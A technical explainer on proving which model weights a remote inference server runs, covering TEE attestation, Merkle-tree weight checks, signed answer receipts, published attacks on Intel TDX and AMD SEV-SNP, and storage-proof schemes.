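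Intel calls the combined check composite attestation. Software in the virtual machine collects a TDX quote and a report from each GPU, up to eight in one request. Intel Trust Authority verifies the quote, forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's verification service, and puts both sets of results into one signed token. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token and the server gets no key. Intel also offers a verifier that customers can run locally, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

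Two valid reports in one token don't by themselves prove that the CPU and the GPU are connected. An operator could try to pair a sealed virtual machine with a report from a well-configured GPU in another rack. Proof of the connection depends on the driver, which runs inside the virtual machine and opens an encrypted session with the GPU. On an H100, the two sides protect this traffic with 44 keys derived from one shared secret. An approved driver and approved attestation software collect the report from the GPU at the other end of that session. A modified driver might collect it from a different GPU, so the CPU's measurements have to cover both the driver and the attestation software.

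Servers with many GPUs also contain NVSwitches, chips that carry data between the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes a separate attestation for the switches. This matters for the example because the model is split across GPUs that have to exchange data.

The result for the whole server should be no better than the result for its worst component. In one of Intel's sample tokens, both GPUs have valid certificates, valid signatures and the correct nonce, but the measurements of one don't match, so the overall result is false. The token also has an entry for each GPU, so the operator can tell which one failed and take it out of service.

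### Weights that arrive after launch

The key service has now verified that the right loader is running on sealed hardware, but the launch measurement doesn't cover the weights, which the server reads from a disk later, or anything else that happens after start-up. If an intruder exploits a flaw to take over a running program, the program's measurement still matches the approved version's, because the machine computed it when the program started.

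The launch measurement can cover the weights indirectly if the measured software includes a program that checks the weights as they arrive, along with the value to check them against. Tinfoil, a company that sells inference in TEEs, built a tool called Modelwrap that works this way and announced it in February 2026 (Tinfoil, 2026).

Modelwrap uses a Merkle tree, which lets the server check small parts of the file separately against a single short hash. With one ordinary hash of the whole file, the server would have to read all 140 GB before it could confirm the first byte, and a malicious host could change the disk between that check and when vLLM reads the file.

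To build the tree, a program cuts the data into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so 128 hashes fill another 4 KiB block. The program then hashes these hash blocks and repeats this until one block is left.

| Level | Number of 4 KiB blocks | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 34,179,688 | The weights |
| 1 | 267,029 | Hashes of the data blocks |
| 2 | 2,087 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks |
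| 3 | 17 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks |
| 4 | 1 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks |

The root is the hash of the one block at level 4. Changing a single bit of the weights changes the hash of its data block and every hash on the path up to the root. To check one data block, the server needs only that block and the four hash blocks above it, about 20 KB. It hashes the data block and looks for the result in the level 1 block, then hashes that block and looks for the result in the level 2 block, and so on up to the level 4 block, whose hash it compares with the root.

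Tinfoil's introduction to Merkle trees describes hashing pairs of hashes, which would take 26 levels for this file, but its benchmark section specifies 128 branches at each node. The 128-branch tree fits the storage figures, since the hash blocks in the example add up to 1.1 GB, or 0.79% of the weights, and Tinfoil measured an overhead of about 0.8%.

### How Modelwrap works

Modelwrap first produces a public commitment to the weights. It downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and checks the files against the site's checksums. It then arranges the files in a fixed order, packs them into a read-only disk image and computes the root hash. The order is fixed so that anyone who repeats the procedure should get the same root hash.

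Tinfoil then puts the root hash on the kernel's command line, which the machine measures at start-up, so a server that starts with a different root will have different measurements. The measured software also includes dm-verity, the part of the Linux kernel that does the checking. Whenever vLLM reads a block of the weights, dm-verity checks it against the root, which requires no changes to vLLM. If the block doesn't match, vLLM gets an error instead of the data.

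Finally, the client obtains the server's attestation report, verifies it and confirms that the measurements are those of a server with the expected root. For a public model, the client can compute the root independently by running Modelwrap on the published weights. For a private model, a user without the weights can't compute the root but can still confirm that it is the same as last week. An owner who also wants to hide the weights from Tinfoil can encrypt the disk and release the key only to an attested TEE, as the developer in the running example does.

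Tinfoil, which makes Modelwrap, says it hasn't seen any other inference provider offer such a strong guarantee. That claim is hard to check, but Modelwrap's design doesn't depend on it. Modelwrap is open source, and Android phones have used its main component since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. In Tinfoil's own tests on a fast disk, the checks made loading about 80% slower, so a load that took 70 seconds would take about two minutes. The checks don't slow down inference, because the weights are already in GPU memory by then.

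The root hash shows only which bytes vLLM could read from the disk, while Tinfoil's title promises proof of "exactly what model is running". The measured software determines everything that happens after the read. Like any hash of the weight file, the root hash stays the same if the operator adds an adapter or has vLLM round the weights to fewer bits, so the verifier has to confirm that the measured configuration also includes the launch options.

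OpenSSF's program checks signed model files only once, so it misses later changes to the disk. Modelwrap catches them because it uses dm-verity, which checks each block as the server reads it and returns an error if the block has changed.

### A receipt for each answer

An attestation report describes one machine, but the address a user sends requests to may lead to a router that chooses among twenty servers. If nineteen are attested and the other runs the cheaper 35 GB copy, a genuine report from one of the nineteen doesn't show which server wrote a particular answer. An encrypted connection that ends inside an attested TEE helps if the approved software there doesn't forward the request to another machine. However, the connection doesn't give the user any evidence to show an auditor six months later.

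*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each answer. Tsyrulnikov submitted it to the IETF as a draft, with a stated expiry date of 2 September 2026, and it is not an adopted standard. A receipt contains hashes of the weights, the request, the response and the server's attestation document, along with some of the measurement registers, a timestamp and a counter. Users can hash their own copies of the request and response to confirm that the receipt matches that exchange.

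The verifier checks the receipt's format, then its signature, then whether each entry is well formed (a model hash of all zeros fails), and finally whether the receipt meets the verifier's own policy. It rejects the receipt if any check fails. The policy may require a particular model hash, a recent timestamp or the user's nonce. A test receipt was 599 bytes. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, estimates that the hashing and signing take about 37 millionths of a second for a short request and answer, so overhead is unlikely to be an obstacle.

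The receipt's value as proof depends on the key that signed it. The draft doesn't define how this key relates to the TEE, but it recommends that the server generate the key inside the TEE and include the public key in the attestation document, for example in TDX's report data. If a provider doesn't follow this recommendation, an operator can create a key on his laptop and sign receipts that list the full model's hash for answers from the 35 GB copy. The receipt contains only the hash of the attestation document, so the verifier has to obtain the document and appraise it separately.

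The draft also has an entry called "security_mode", with values such as "FullAttestation". The server's software fills in this value, and the draft classes it as informational, so it doesn't prove which mode the server is in. The evidence for the mode is in the attestation document. For TDX, the receipt lists the launch measurement and only two of the four other registers. The kernel command line usually goes into a register that the receipt omits, so a verifier looking for Modelwrap's root hash would again need the full attestation document.

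The timestamp has a similar weakness. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, one of the platforms the draft supports, the clock comes from the host, so an operator who controls the host could shift it. A nonce from the user is better evidence that the receipt is new.

### A refusal with valid signatures

Suppose the example server, now with two GPUs and Modelwrap, requests the key to the weights. The verifier gets a complete set of evidence and appraises it as follows.

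| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPU certificates and signature | Valid up to Intel's root, none revoked | Pass |
| Nonce and public key | Their hash matches the report data | Pass |
| CPU firmware | Current version | Pass |
| CPU measurements | Match the approved software and the root hash of the weights | Pass |
| GPU certificates and signatures | Valid up to NVIDIA's root, none revoked | Pass |
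| GPU measurements and settings | Match on both GPUs, debugging disabled | Pass |
| TDX attributes | 0100001000000000, debug bit set | Fail |

The key service has to refuse to send the model's key. The signatures are genuine, but they authenticate a statement that the host is allowed to read this virtual machine's memory, which contains the loader's temporary private key. If the service sent the model's key, the host could copy the private key, decrypt the reply and then decrypt the 140 GB file in storage. The protected GPUs wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker wouldn't need them.

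A policy assembled from Intel's examples could miss debug mode. Intel published nine sample policies for GPU results, and describes most of its example appraisals as fragments to combine. The samples test signatures, measurements, versions and secure boot, but none tests a debug field for either the GPU or the CPU. The key service needs an explicit rule that the TDX debug bit must be zero, and it should treat a missing value as a failure.

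An engineer most likely started the virtual machine in debug mode for a test and forgot about it. He can't clear the debug bit while the machine is running, so he has to shut it down and start another with debugging off. The new machine will generate a new key pair and request a new report.

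## Where the attested mode and the real mode came apart

The restarted server sends its new report. The debug bit is zero, every other check passes, and the key service releases the key to the weights. This relies on four assumptions: the reported settings won't change while the server runs, the processor's protections work, nobody outside the processor can use its signing key, and the report comes from the machine that will receive the weights. Since October 2025, researchers have published cases of each assumption failing.

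Some of the attacks need only software control of the host, which every operator has. Others require someone to open the server and install a small circuit board.

### Debug mode switched on after attestation

The debug setting of a TDX virtual machine is designed to stay fixed until the machine shuts down. Google researchers found an exception while reviewing TDX with Intel's help (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*).

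Live migration means moving a virtual machine to another physical server while it runs. Cloud providers use it to repair or update a server without interrupting their customers. Version 1.5 of the TDX module supports live migration and virtual machines nested inside protected ones, and it has 34,862 more lines of code than version 1.0. The module encrypts the virtual machine's memory and settings during the move because both hosts are untrusted. The virtual machine runs as usual, without detecting the move.

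The review took place in the second and third quarters of 2025. Intel supplied documentation and the module's source code. Unlike in Google's previous review, the team also had a server that could run TDX, so they built a toolkit to test suspected flaws on real hardware. They searched the code by hand, with conventional analysis tools, and with Google's Gemini model. Gemini's findings led to three of the five confirmed vulnerabilities, but many of its other bug reports looked accurate and were wrong, so experts had to check each one.

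| Findings | Number | Severity (out of 10) | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 1 | 7.9 | Full control of a protected virtual machine |
| Memory leaks | 4 | 4.1 to 4.4 | Parts of the TDX module's own confidential memory |
| Other bugs and weaknesses | 11 | Not rated | Various; Intel doesn't class them as vulnerabilities |

The number of flaws may be higher. The helper program that negotiates a migration wasn't ready, so the team didn't review it. They also didn't review the closed-source component that verifies the platform's configuration. They excluded the Quoting Enclave, which signs the quotes, and attacks that learn secrets from a virtual machine's pattern of memory use.

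CVE-2025-30513 is a check-to-use gap in the TDX module. Swidowski and colleagues describe a scenario in which a virtual machine starts with debugging off, passes attestation and receives its owner's secrets. Its host then migrates it to a server that an attacker controls. During the transfer, the attacker can turn the arriving copy into a debug machine, which gives the host access to all its private memory.

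The attacker needs privileged control of the receiving host but no physical access. The sending and receiving hosts can be the same computer, as they were in the team's demonstration. In that arrangement, an operator could start a migration, never finish it, and read the original machine's memory at any time. The debug flag would be set only on the unfinished copy, so a new report from the original should still show debugging off.

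Intel (2026) rates the flaw as high severity in an advisory of 10 February and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and several Xeon 6 models as affected. The advisory also covers a sixth vulnerability, a denial-of-service flaw that Intel's staff found. Intel had distributed corrected modules between September and December 2025, before anyone published the details. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against its confidential-computing customers.

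Intel also planned a Trusted Computing Base (TCB) Recovery, which changes how attestation results describe older versions of the module. The TCB is the set of parts that have to work correctly for the system to be secure. After the recovery, a relying party can tell whether a server has the fix.

Until every server has the fix, Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check the attestation report to confirm that migration is disabled on their machine. The migration flag is in the same attributes field as the debug bit, so the key service in the example could check both at once. Customers who need migration should set a minimum security version for the receiving host. Otherwise, a machine that started on a patched server could later move to a vulnerable one.

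### Processors that reported success without being protected

AMD's SEV-SNP relies on a table that records each memory page's owner and what that owner may do with it. A security co-processor on the chip fills in this table at start-up and later signs the attestation reports. If the co-processor proceeds as though it had set up the table when it has not, the server can appear healthy even though the host can change the protections.

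Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack of this kind, in April 2026. It uses only software and gives a malicious host full read and write access to protected memory, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. The host can also forge attestation reports.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-54510 and rates its severity as moderate, at 5.9. The attacker needs administrative privileges on the host. The score includes a high impact on integrity but none on confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the read access Tom's Hardware describes. Read access is the more serious problem for a developer worried about stolen weights, so the score is a poor guide to how urgently the key service should act.

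AMD says the flaw affects some products based on Zen 5, its newest processor design in these tests, but lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series of server processors. AMD released the fixes between 26 November and 15 December 2025, about four months before the bulletin. The bulletin also gives the minimum security version that a verifier should require in each series' attestation reports.

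The same co-processor failed in a second attack from ETH Zurich. *Mior* (2026) reports that the co-processor's start-up checks passed while critical memory protections remained uninitialized. The researchers then turned on debugging for a virtual machine that had it disabled, and they read and changed the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In another test, a malicious virtual machine obtained reports containing the measurement of a harmless one. A verifier comparing that measurement with its reference value would have approved the malicious machine.

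Mior requires control of the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server), plus an attached device such as a graphics card. That is a lot of access for an intruder, but an operator who owns the server has all of it. The researchers point out that AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker who modifies it.

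The team tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 based on Zen 5. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected but had no setup for changing the BIOS on those. An optional feature that stops the host from reading even the encrypted contents of memory didn't prevent the attack.

AMD lists a firmware fix for the co-processor dated 12 August 2026, and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Customers have to get the BIOS update from the company that made their server, which can add more delay. The Hacker News reports that Mior is unrelated to the Fabricked flaw and its fix. RMPocalypse, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, also corrupted the same table during start-up. After three separate attacks on this step, a developer should assume that the latest fix closes only one flaw and plan for another.

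Even an accurate report may also fail to protect the secrets. In Skyfall, which became public alongside Mior, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google showed that a malicious host could recover data from an SEV-SNP machine through tiny differences in timing. They obtained a disk-encryption key, the same kind of secret that the key service sends to the loader. They made the test easier by changing the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was exposed, though they say a real attacker could use an existing technique instead. AMD's processor update for Skyfall is also dated 12 August. The attack works even when the virtual machine's settings are reported accurately, so checking them more strictly wouldn't have prevented it.

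### A signing key stolen for under $1,000

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack on server memory using equipment built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The device is an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and lets the attacker observe the traffic. The researchers first disclosed the attack in October 2025.

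These server processors encrypt the traffic deterministically, so the same data written to the same place always look the same. An observer can't read the data directly but can recognise repeats. The researchers combined this with software control of the host to recover a key that Intel's certificates authenticate. The machines were fully updated and had the status "UpToDate", the best result Intel's attestation gives.

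Someone with this key can sign a false report on any computer. The report can contain the approved measurements, the correct nonce, a current firmware version and a debug bit of zero. In the running example, it would pass every CPU check on the key service's list, even though the computer that sent it has no TEE. The key service would then encrypt the model's key to a public key that the attacker had generated in ordinary memory.

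The team also extracted signing keys from cryptographic software running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The feature that hides encrypted memory from the host didn't prevent this, because the interposer reads the memory traffic directly.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the researchers extended their earlier work to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. It offers no fix and says the research doesn't change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated a microcode update can't change the memory encryption on existing processors, so they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

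### Old memory contents that pass for new ones

TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, while DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, interferes with it. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The parts cost $159, not counting assembly or the research needed to design it. The researchers have published the design, so anyone building another can skip most of that research.

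The attack exploits a lack of freshness in the memory encryption of TDX and SEV-SNP. The encryption keeps data confidential, but the processor can't tell whether the data are the latest version. Verifiers face the same problem with old attestation reports and solve it with a nonce. The memory encryption has no equivalent because its designers needed it to cover the large memories of cloud servers.

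The attacker needs control of the host's software and BIOS, plus one brief visit to install the board. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. DDRop works against both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop's runs at full speed.

On TDX, the researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the debug bit. Afterwards, the machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged, so a developer who requested another report would have seen nothing wrong. The attack worked only in TDX's default memory-protection mode. A stronger optional mode, called cryptographic integrity, prevents this kind of tampering with other customers'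 machines.

The researchers achieved the second result in both modes. They started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with a legitimate machine's. When their machine requested a report, the TDX module returned a valid one containing the false measurement. The attack didn't use a stolen key, so Intel had none to revoke. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that this is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read data from it.

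### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, alongside a CPU report signed with a key they had stolen. This let them run GPU work with no TEE protection. One of the two applications they attacked was a front end for a large language model.

An attacker who can forge the CPU's report can defeat composite attestation, which relies on that report to show that the driver is approved. He can then run any driver he likes. NVIDIA's signature remains valid, but the GPU it describes may be a secure one in another building.

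Attested TLS has a similar weakness. It adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, so that a client can check that the server is a genuine TEE. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven methods of binding the attestation evidence to the connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying evidence from a legitimate server while the client unknowingly encrypted its data to a compromised machine.

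SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, which summarises a report by The Register, attributes the problem to the protocol checking the integrity of the software but not the location of the server. It identifies the vulnerability as CVE-2026-33697, gives its severity as high, and lists Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as affected. Because the account is second-hand, it supports the general warning better than any conclusion about how exposed either product is.

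The running example is less exposed to simple relaying than a user who sends prompts over attested TLS, because a machine that forwards someone else's report can't decrypt the key service's reply. This protection fails if the loader's private key leaves the TEE, or if the genuine TEE belongs to an attacker who has already put an interposer in it.

### Whether physical access counts

A threat model is a statement of which attackers a design should withstand. Intel and AMD exclude attackers who physically tamper with the memory, and they apply this exclusion consistently to new research. Intel argues that attacks through the memory bus are outside the scope of its type of memory encryption. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* is a response to an earlier attack by some of the researchers behind DDRop and others. In it, the company says it plans no mitigation because the attack is outside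 SEV-SNP's published threat model.

Companies sometimes offer fixes despite the exclusion. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers them for another attack that needs physical access, as an extra layer of defence. That attack affected firmware, which AMD can update on processors already in use. The memory encryption, however, is part of the chip, so a company that accepted responsibility for interposers might have to redesign the processor.

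De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider. The provider's technicians and contractors can reach the server racks, somebody could plant an interposer during delivery, and a government could compel the provider to grant access. Chuang and colleagues say that TEE processors are designed for data centres where the operator provides the physical security, but many customers choose them so that they don't have to trust the operator.

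Intel and AMD accurately describe the limits of their products, and a customer who has read those limits has no reason to feel deceived. But when the operator is the party being checked, excluding physical attacks means assuming the operator won't do something it can easily do. The developer in the example has put the weights in another company's building. If the worry is that this company might steal them, the researchers' threat model applies, and a valid report from the processor isn't enough. The price of the equipment is also unlikely to deter the company, since $159 is trivial next to the value of a model worth protecting this carefully.

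For a developer who trusts the company but not every administrator, the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks matters much less. Neither a remote intruder nor an administrator who never enters the building can insert an interposer. Attestation on updated processors still protects against many such people, although Mior shows that even software-only protection can fail.

### Which remedies work against which failures

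No single remedy covers all these cases.

| Remedy | What it helps against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Updated firmware, with older versions refused | CVE-2025-30513, Fabricked, Mior | Physical attacks on the memory bus; relayed reports |
| Repeated attestation | Firmware flaws that became known after the first check | Forged reports, and attacks that leave the report unchanged |
| Guarded premises | Interposers in the guarded server | Software attacks; reports forged with another machine's key |
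| A list of known processors | Reports from a stranger's machine | Attacks on a processor on the list |

A firmware update protects the weights only if the operator installs it, so the key service has to refuse servers running older versions. AMD, for example, sets the minimum security version against Fabricked at 5 for EPYC 9005 processors. A server that met this minimum could still be vulnerable to Mior, so somebody has to raise the minimum after each new disclosure. In the months between discovery and repair, when the key service has no fix to require, the developer's best option is to avoid the flawed feature, as customers could with live migration.

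Repeated attestation can reveal that a server is running firmware that was acceptable in January but known to be flawed in February, provided the verifier's data are current. However often it was repeated, it would probably have missed an unfinished migration, and it would have missed DDRop's temporary switch to debug mode, because the machine's own report stays the same in both cases.

Guarding the premises addresses the physical attacks, but if the operator is the suspect, the operator's locks and cameras prove little, and the developer needs its own staff or an independent inspector. The guarding also has to cover deliveries and repairs, since an interposer can arrive inside the server or be installed during a brief maintenance visit.

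However well a server is guarded, an attacker elsewhere can buy the same model of processor, extract its key and request the weights in the guarded server's place. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest that users accept only particular processors known to be in physically secure locations, or at least verify the location. They report that several cryptocurrency deployments are adopting both approaches.

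In the running example, the developer could inspect the server at installation, record the identity of its CPU and each GPU, and have the key service refuse every other chip. A key stolen from another processor would then fail, as would a borrowed GPU report. The operator could still open the listed server after the inspectors leave, so the list's protection depends on how well those machines are guarded.

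## Challenging the stored or loaded contents

In a content-based check, the verifier sends a challenge that nobody can answer correctly without reading the actual data. The check needs no secret in the server's hardware, unlike attestation, where an attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can forge its reports.

In the running example, the developer might run such a check a month after releasing the key to find out whether the server still has the approved 140 GB of weights or only the 35 GB copy.

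### Hashing all the weights with a fresh nonce

In the most thorough check, the verifier sends a nonce and the server returns this value:

answer = H(nonce || weights)

The verifier computes the same value from its own copy of the weights and compares the two.

The nonce has to come before the weights in the hash input. SHA-256 processes its input in order and keeps little more than a 32-byte running result. If the nonce came last, the server could process the weights once, save the running result, delete the file and still answer every later challenge.

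A verifier who doesn't want to keep 140 GB can prepare the answers in advance. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) describes a version in which the verifier hashes the file with several secret keys before handing it over, then reveals one key at each check. Each key works only once, since the server could store the answer afterwards. The verifier's storage grows with the number of checks, which Juels and Kaliski count as a drawback, but a year of daily checks on a single model takes only 365 keys and 365 hashes, about 23 KB in total.

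Their more serious objection is that the server has to read the whole file for each challenge, which takes 70 seconds for the example model. One server could do this once a day, but an archive with thousands of models would spend much of its time answering challenges.

### Checking a random sample of blocks

To save time, the verifier can challenge only some of the data. Suppose the file consists of 34,179,688 blocks of 4 KiB, as in the Merkle tree for the example model, and somebody has changed a fraction *f* of them. A randomly chosen block is unchanged with probability 1 − *f*. If the verifier chooses *k* blocks independently, all of them are unchanged with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The probability of finding at least one changed block is therefore:

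P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the blocks have been changed (*f*) and the verifier checks 460 random blocks (*k*), the probability of missing the change is 0.99^460, or about 0.0098, so the verifier detects it with about 99% probability. For a given *f* and *k*, the file's size doesn't affect this result. The 460 blocks add up to 1.9 MB, which the server can read almost instantly.

| Blocks changed | Share of the file | Chance that 460 samples detect it | Samples needed for a 99% chance |
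|---|---|---|---|
| 341,797 | 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 34,180 | 0.1% | 37% | About 4,600 |
| 3,418 | 0.01% | 4.5% | About 46,000 |
| 1 | 0.000003% | 0.0013% | About 33.8 million |

In practice, the verifier would choose 460 different blocks, which makes detection slightly more likely than the formula predicts. If only one block has changed, the chance of finding it equals the share of the file the verifier samples. A 99% chance therefore requires sampling 99% of the file, so the verifier might as well challenge all of it.

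Whether sampling is enough depends on the change the developer is worried about. Replacing the model with the 35 GB copy alters almost every block, so a few samples would detect it. If someone retrained one of 80 equally large layers, 1.25% of the blocks would change, and 460 samples would detect that with 99.7% probability. But an intruder who changed only the 2,048 weights in a single block would almost certainly escape notice. A developer who needs to confirm an exact match with the approved version needs a full read, either through a keyed hash or through trusted software that checks each block as the server loads it.

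The sample must also be unpredictable to the server, which could otherwise keep only the 460 sampled blocks and discard the rest.

### Provable data possession and proofs of retrievability

The verifier needs a way to check the sampled blocks without a copy of the file. With a binary Merkle tree, the server can return each block with the 26 hashes needed to check it, for a total of about 2.3 MB for 460 blocks. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns et al., 2007) introduced a method with a much shorter proof.

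Before handing over the file, its owner uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block. The server stores the tags with the file, and the owner can delete its own copies of both. The tags are homomorphic, meaning anyone can combine the tags of two blocks into a valid tag for the sum of the blocks. When the verifier challenges 460 blocks, the server combines them into one value and their tags into one tag. The verifier uses the owner's key to check that the two match. The server can't forge a tag for a block it has altered, because it doesn't have the key.

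The challenge and the response are each slightly over one kilobit, or about 130 bytes, however large the file is. The owner can repeat the check as often as he likes. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a later, extended account by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, reported that checking a 64 MB file took about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without. Disk speed limited their program more than the cryptography did.

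In Juels and Kaliski's main method, a proof of retrievability, the owner instead handles small changes by encoding the file with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant data so that he can repair limited damage. He then encrypts the result and hides random check blocks called sentinels in it. The server can't tell the sentinels from the rest of the file. At each check, the verifier names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values.

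In one example from Juels and Kaliski, the server corrupts three random bits. The verifier probably won't notice, but the owner can still recover the whole file. In another, the server corrupts 20% of the blocks. The owner probably can't recover the file, but each sentinel has about a one-in-five chance of revealing the damage, so a few hundred sentinels make detection nearly certain. The encoding typically adds about 15% to the file's size, which would bring the example file to 161 GB. Shacham and Waters, in *Compact Proofs of Retrievability*, later gave the first such schemes with full security proofs against arbitrary adversaries.

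For an attacker who wants to destroy data without detection, Ateniese and colleagues write the probability of success as:

P(attack) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detect))

With redundancy, a small attack does no lasting damage and a large one is easy to detect, so the probability that an attack does lasting damage and escapes detection stays small. In one analysis, adding redundancy to sampling reduced this probability from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

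This result is less useful for a model server than for a backup. The owner of a backup only needs to be able to repair the file, but the developer in the example wants to know which weights the server is using now. The redundancy doesn't stop an operator from changing 2,048 weights and running the altered model. Proofs of retrievability therefore suit a weight store, where the developer is worried about losing the file. Even there, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge, a server can pass the check and then refuse to return the data.

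### Moving the challenge from disk to GPU memory

A correct answer shows only that the responding program could read the right data from somewhere, perhaps a file the operator keeps on disk for inspection.

A time limit can narrow down where the data are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) measured a peak reading speed of 6,986 GB per second from the memory of a rented B200, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. At that speed, reading 140 GB takes 0.02 seconds, compared with 70 seconds from the example's disk. Hashing would add time, but a limit of a few seconds would still rule out the disk. The verifier would have to know how the serving software arranges the weights in memory, and would also have to know that no faster machine nearby was answering instead.

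Even then, the model may compute its answers from other data. The B200 in the tests had 178 GiB of memory, and the full model and the 35 GB copy together take up 163 GiB. An operator could keep both in GPU memory, using the full model to answer challenges and the smaller copy to serve customers. This wouldn't save memory, but the operator might want the smaller copy's faster answers. Measuring how much GPU memory is in use could expose the second copy.

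### Hourglass schemes for encrypted storage

The developer may also need to know whether a store keeps the weights encrypted. This is easy in the running example, because the developer encrypts the file and withholds the key. It is harder when a cloud provider manages the keys and promises to encrypt the files itself. A provider that stores only the readable version can still answer requests for random blocks of the encrypted file, because it can encrypt those blocks on demand too quickly for the customer to notice.

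In 2012, van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, in *Hourglass Schemes*, proposed adding a transformation that is slow in one direction and easy to reverse. The process has three steps:

1. The provider encrypts the readable file F to produce G, and sends the customer G with a proof that it has encrypted F correctly.
2. The customer applies the hourglass function to G, which produces H, and keeps short values for checking H later. The provider stores H instead of F or G.
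3. At unpredictable times, the customer requests random blocks of H and measures how long the provider takes to reply.

An honest provider reads the blocks from storage. A provider that kept only the unencrypted file F has to encrypt it and then apply the hourglass function, which should take longer than the customer allows.

A simple hourglass function uses a hash with a short output, such as 40 bits. For each block of G, the provider searches for an input that hashes to that block and stores the input as the matching block of H. Each search takes about a trillion attempts, while recovering G takes only one hash per block. This is impractical because an honest provider would have to do the search for every block, and a dishonest one could speed it up with many processors.

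The researchers' more practical functions exploit the time it takes to fetch data. The butterfly function mixes pairs of blocks in rounds, with different pairs each time, until every block of H depends on every block of G. A file with eight blocks needs three rounds. The example model has about 8.75 billion blocks of 16 bytes, so it would need about 33. A provider that has only F must fetch a large part of the file to answer for one block. The permutation function is faster because it only rearranges the data, scattering the contents of each block of H across G. It assumes the provider uses spinning hard disks, which are slow at jumping between distant locations. A third function, based on the RSA cryptosystem, depends on computation instead of storage speed, but it suits only files of modest size.

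With any of these functions, the provider can still store both H for the test and F. The deterrent is the cost of the extra storage. For the butterfly function, van Dijk and colleagues consider a provider that can fetch 5% of the file within the time limit and wants to pass a one-block challenge with 99% probability. Besides F, it has to store data equal to at least 0.99 × 0.95, or 94%, of the file's size.

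That might deter a provider with thousands of customers from neglecting encryption to save money. It would not deter anyone who wants to steal a model, because the extra 132 GB of storage for the example's weights costs $2.64 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte.

The timing assumption is also weaker for weights than for ordinary files. A provider that also serves models may already have the readable weights loaded in very fast memory, and may be able to compute the requested blocks from them in time. The customer would have to set the time limit for the fastest hardware the provider could use, and a limit that short might also fail honest stores with slow disks. Hourglass schemes are therefore best suited to archived weights that no server is running. Van Dijk and colleagues considered trusted hardware as an alternative but objected that the provider has physical access to it, which later interposer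 attacks exploited.

### Proofs of secure erasure

At the end of a contract, the developer may want evidence that the weights are gone. In a proof of secure erasure, the verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for randomly chosen blocks of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that can return all of it has no room for anything else.

This fails if the device can send the random data to another computer, keep its old contents and forward each challenge to that computer. Earlier software-based protocols therefore required someone to isolate the device, for example by jamming its signals or placing it in a metal enclosure.

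*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces isolation with a time limit on each answer. The device may communicate with an accomplice, but the accomplice must be too far away to receive a challenge and return an answer within the limit, so the device has to answer from its own memory.

Three protocols have security proofs. The first sends the device random data equal in size to its whole memory. The second sends only a short seed, from which the device computes a series of linked hashes that fill its memory. If the device discards some hashes to make room for other data, recomputing one takes too long. The third uses the same idea but gives up some security for speed.

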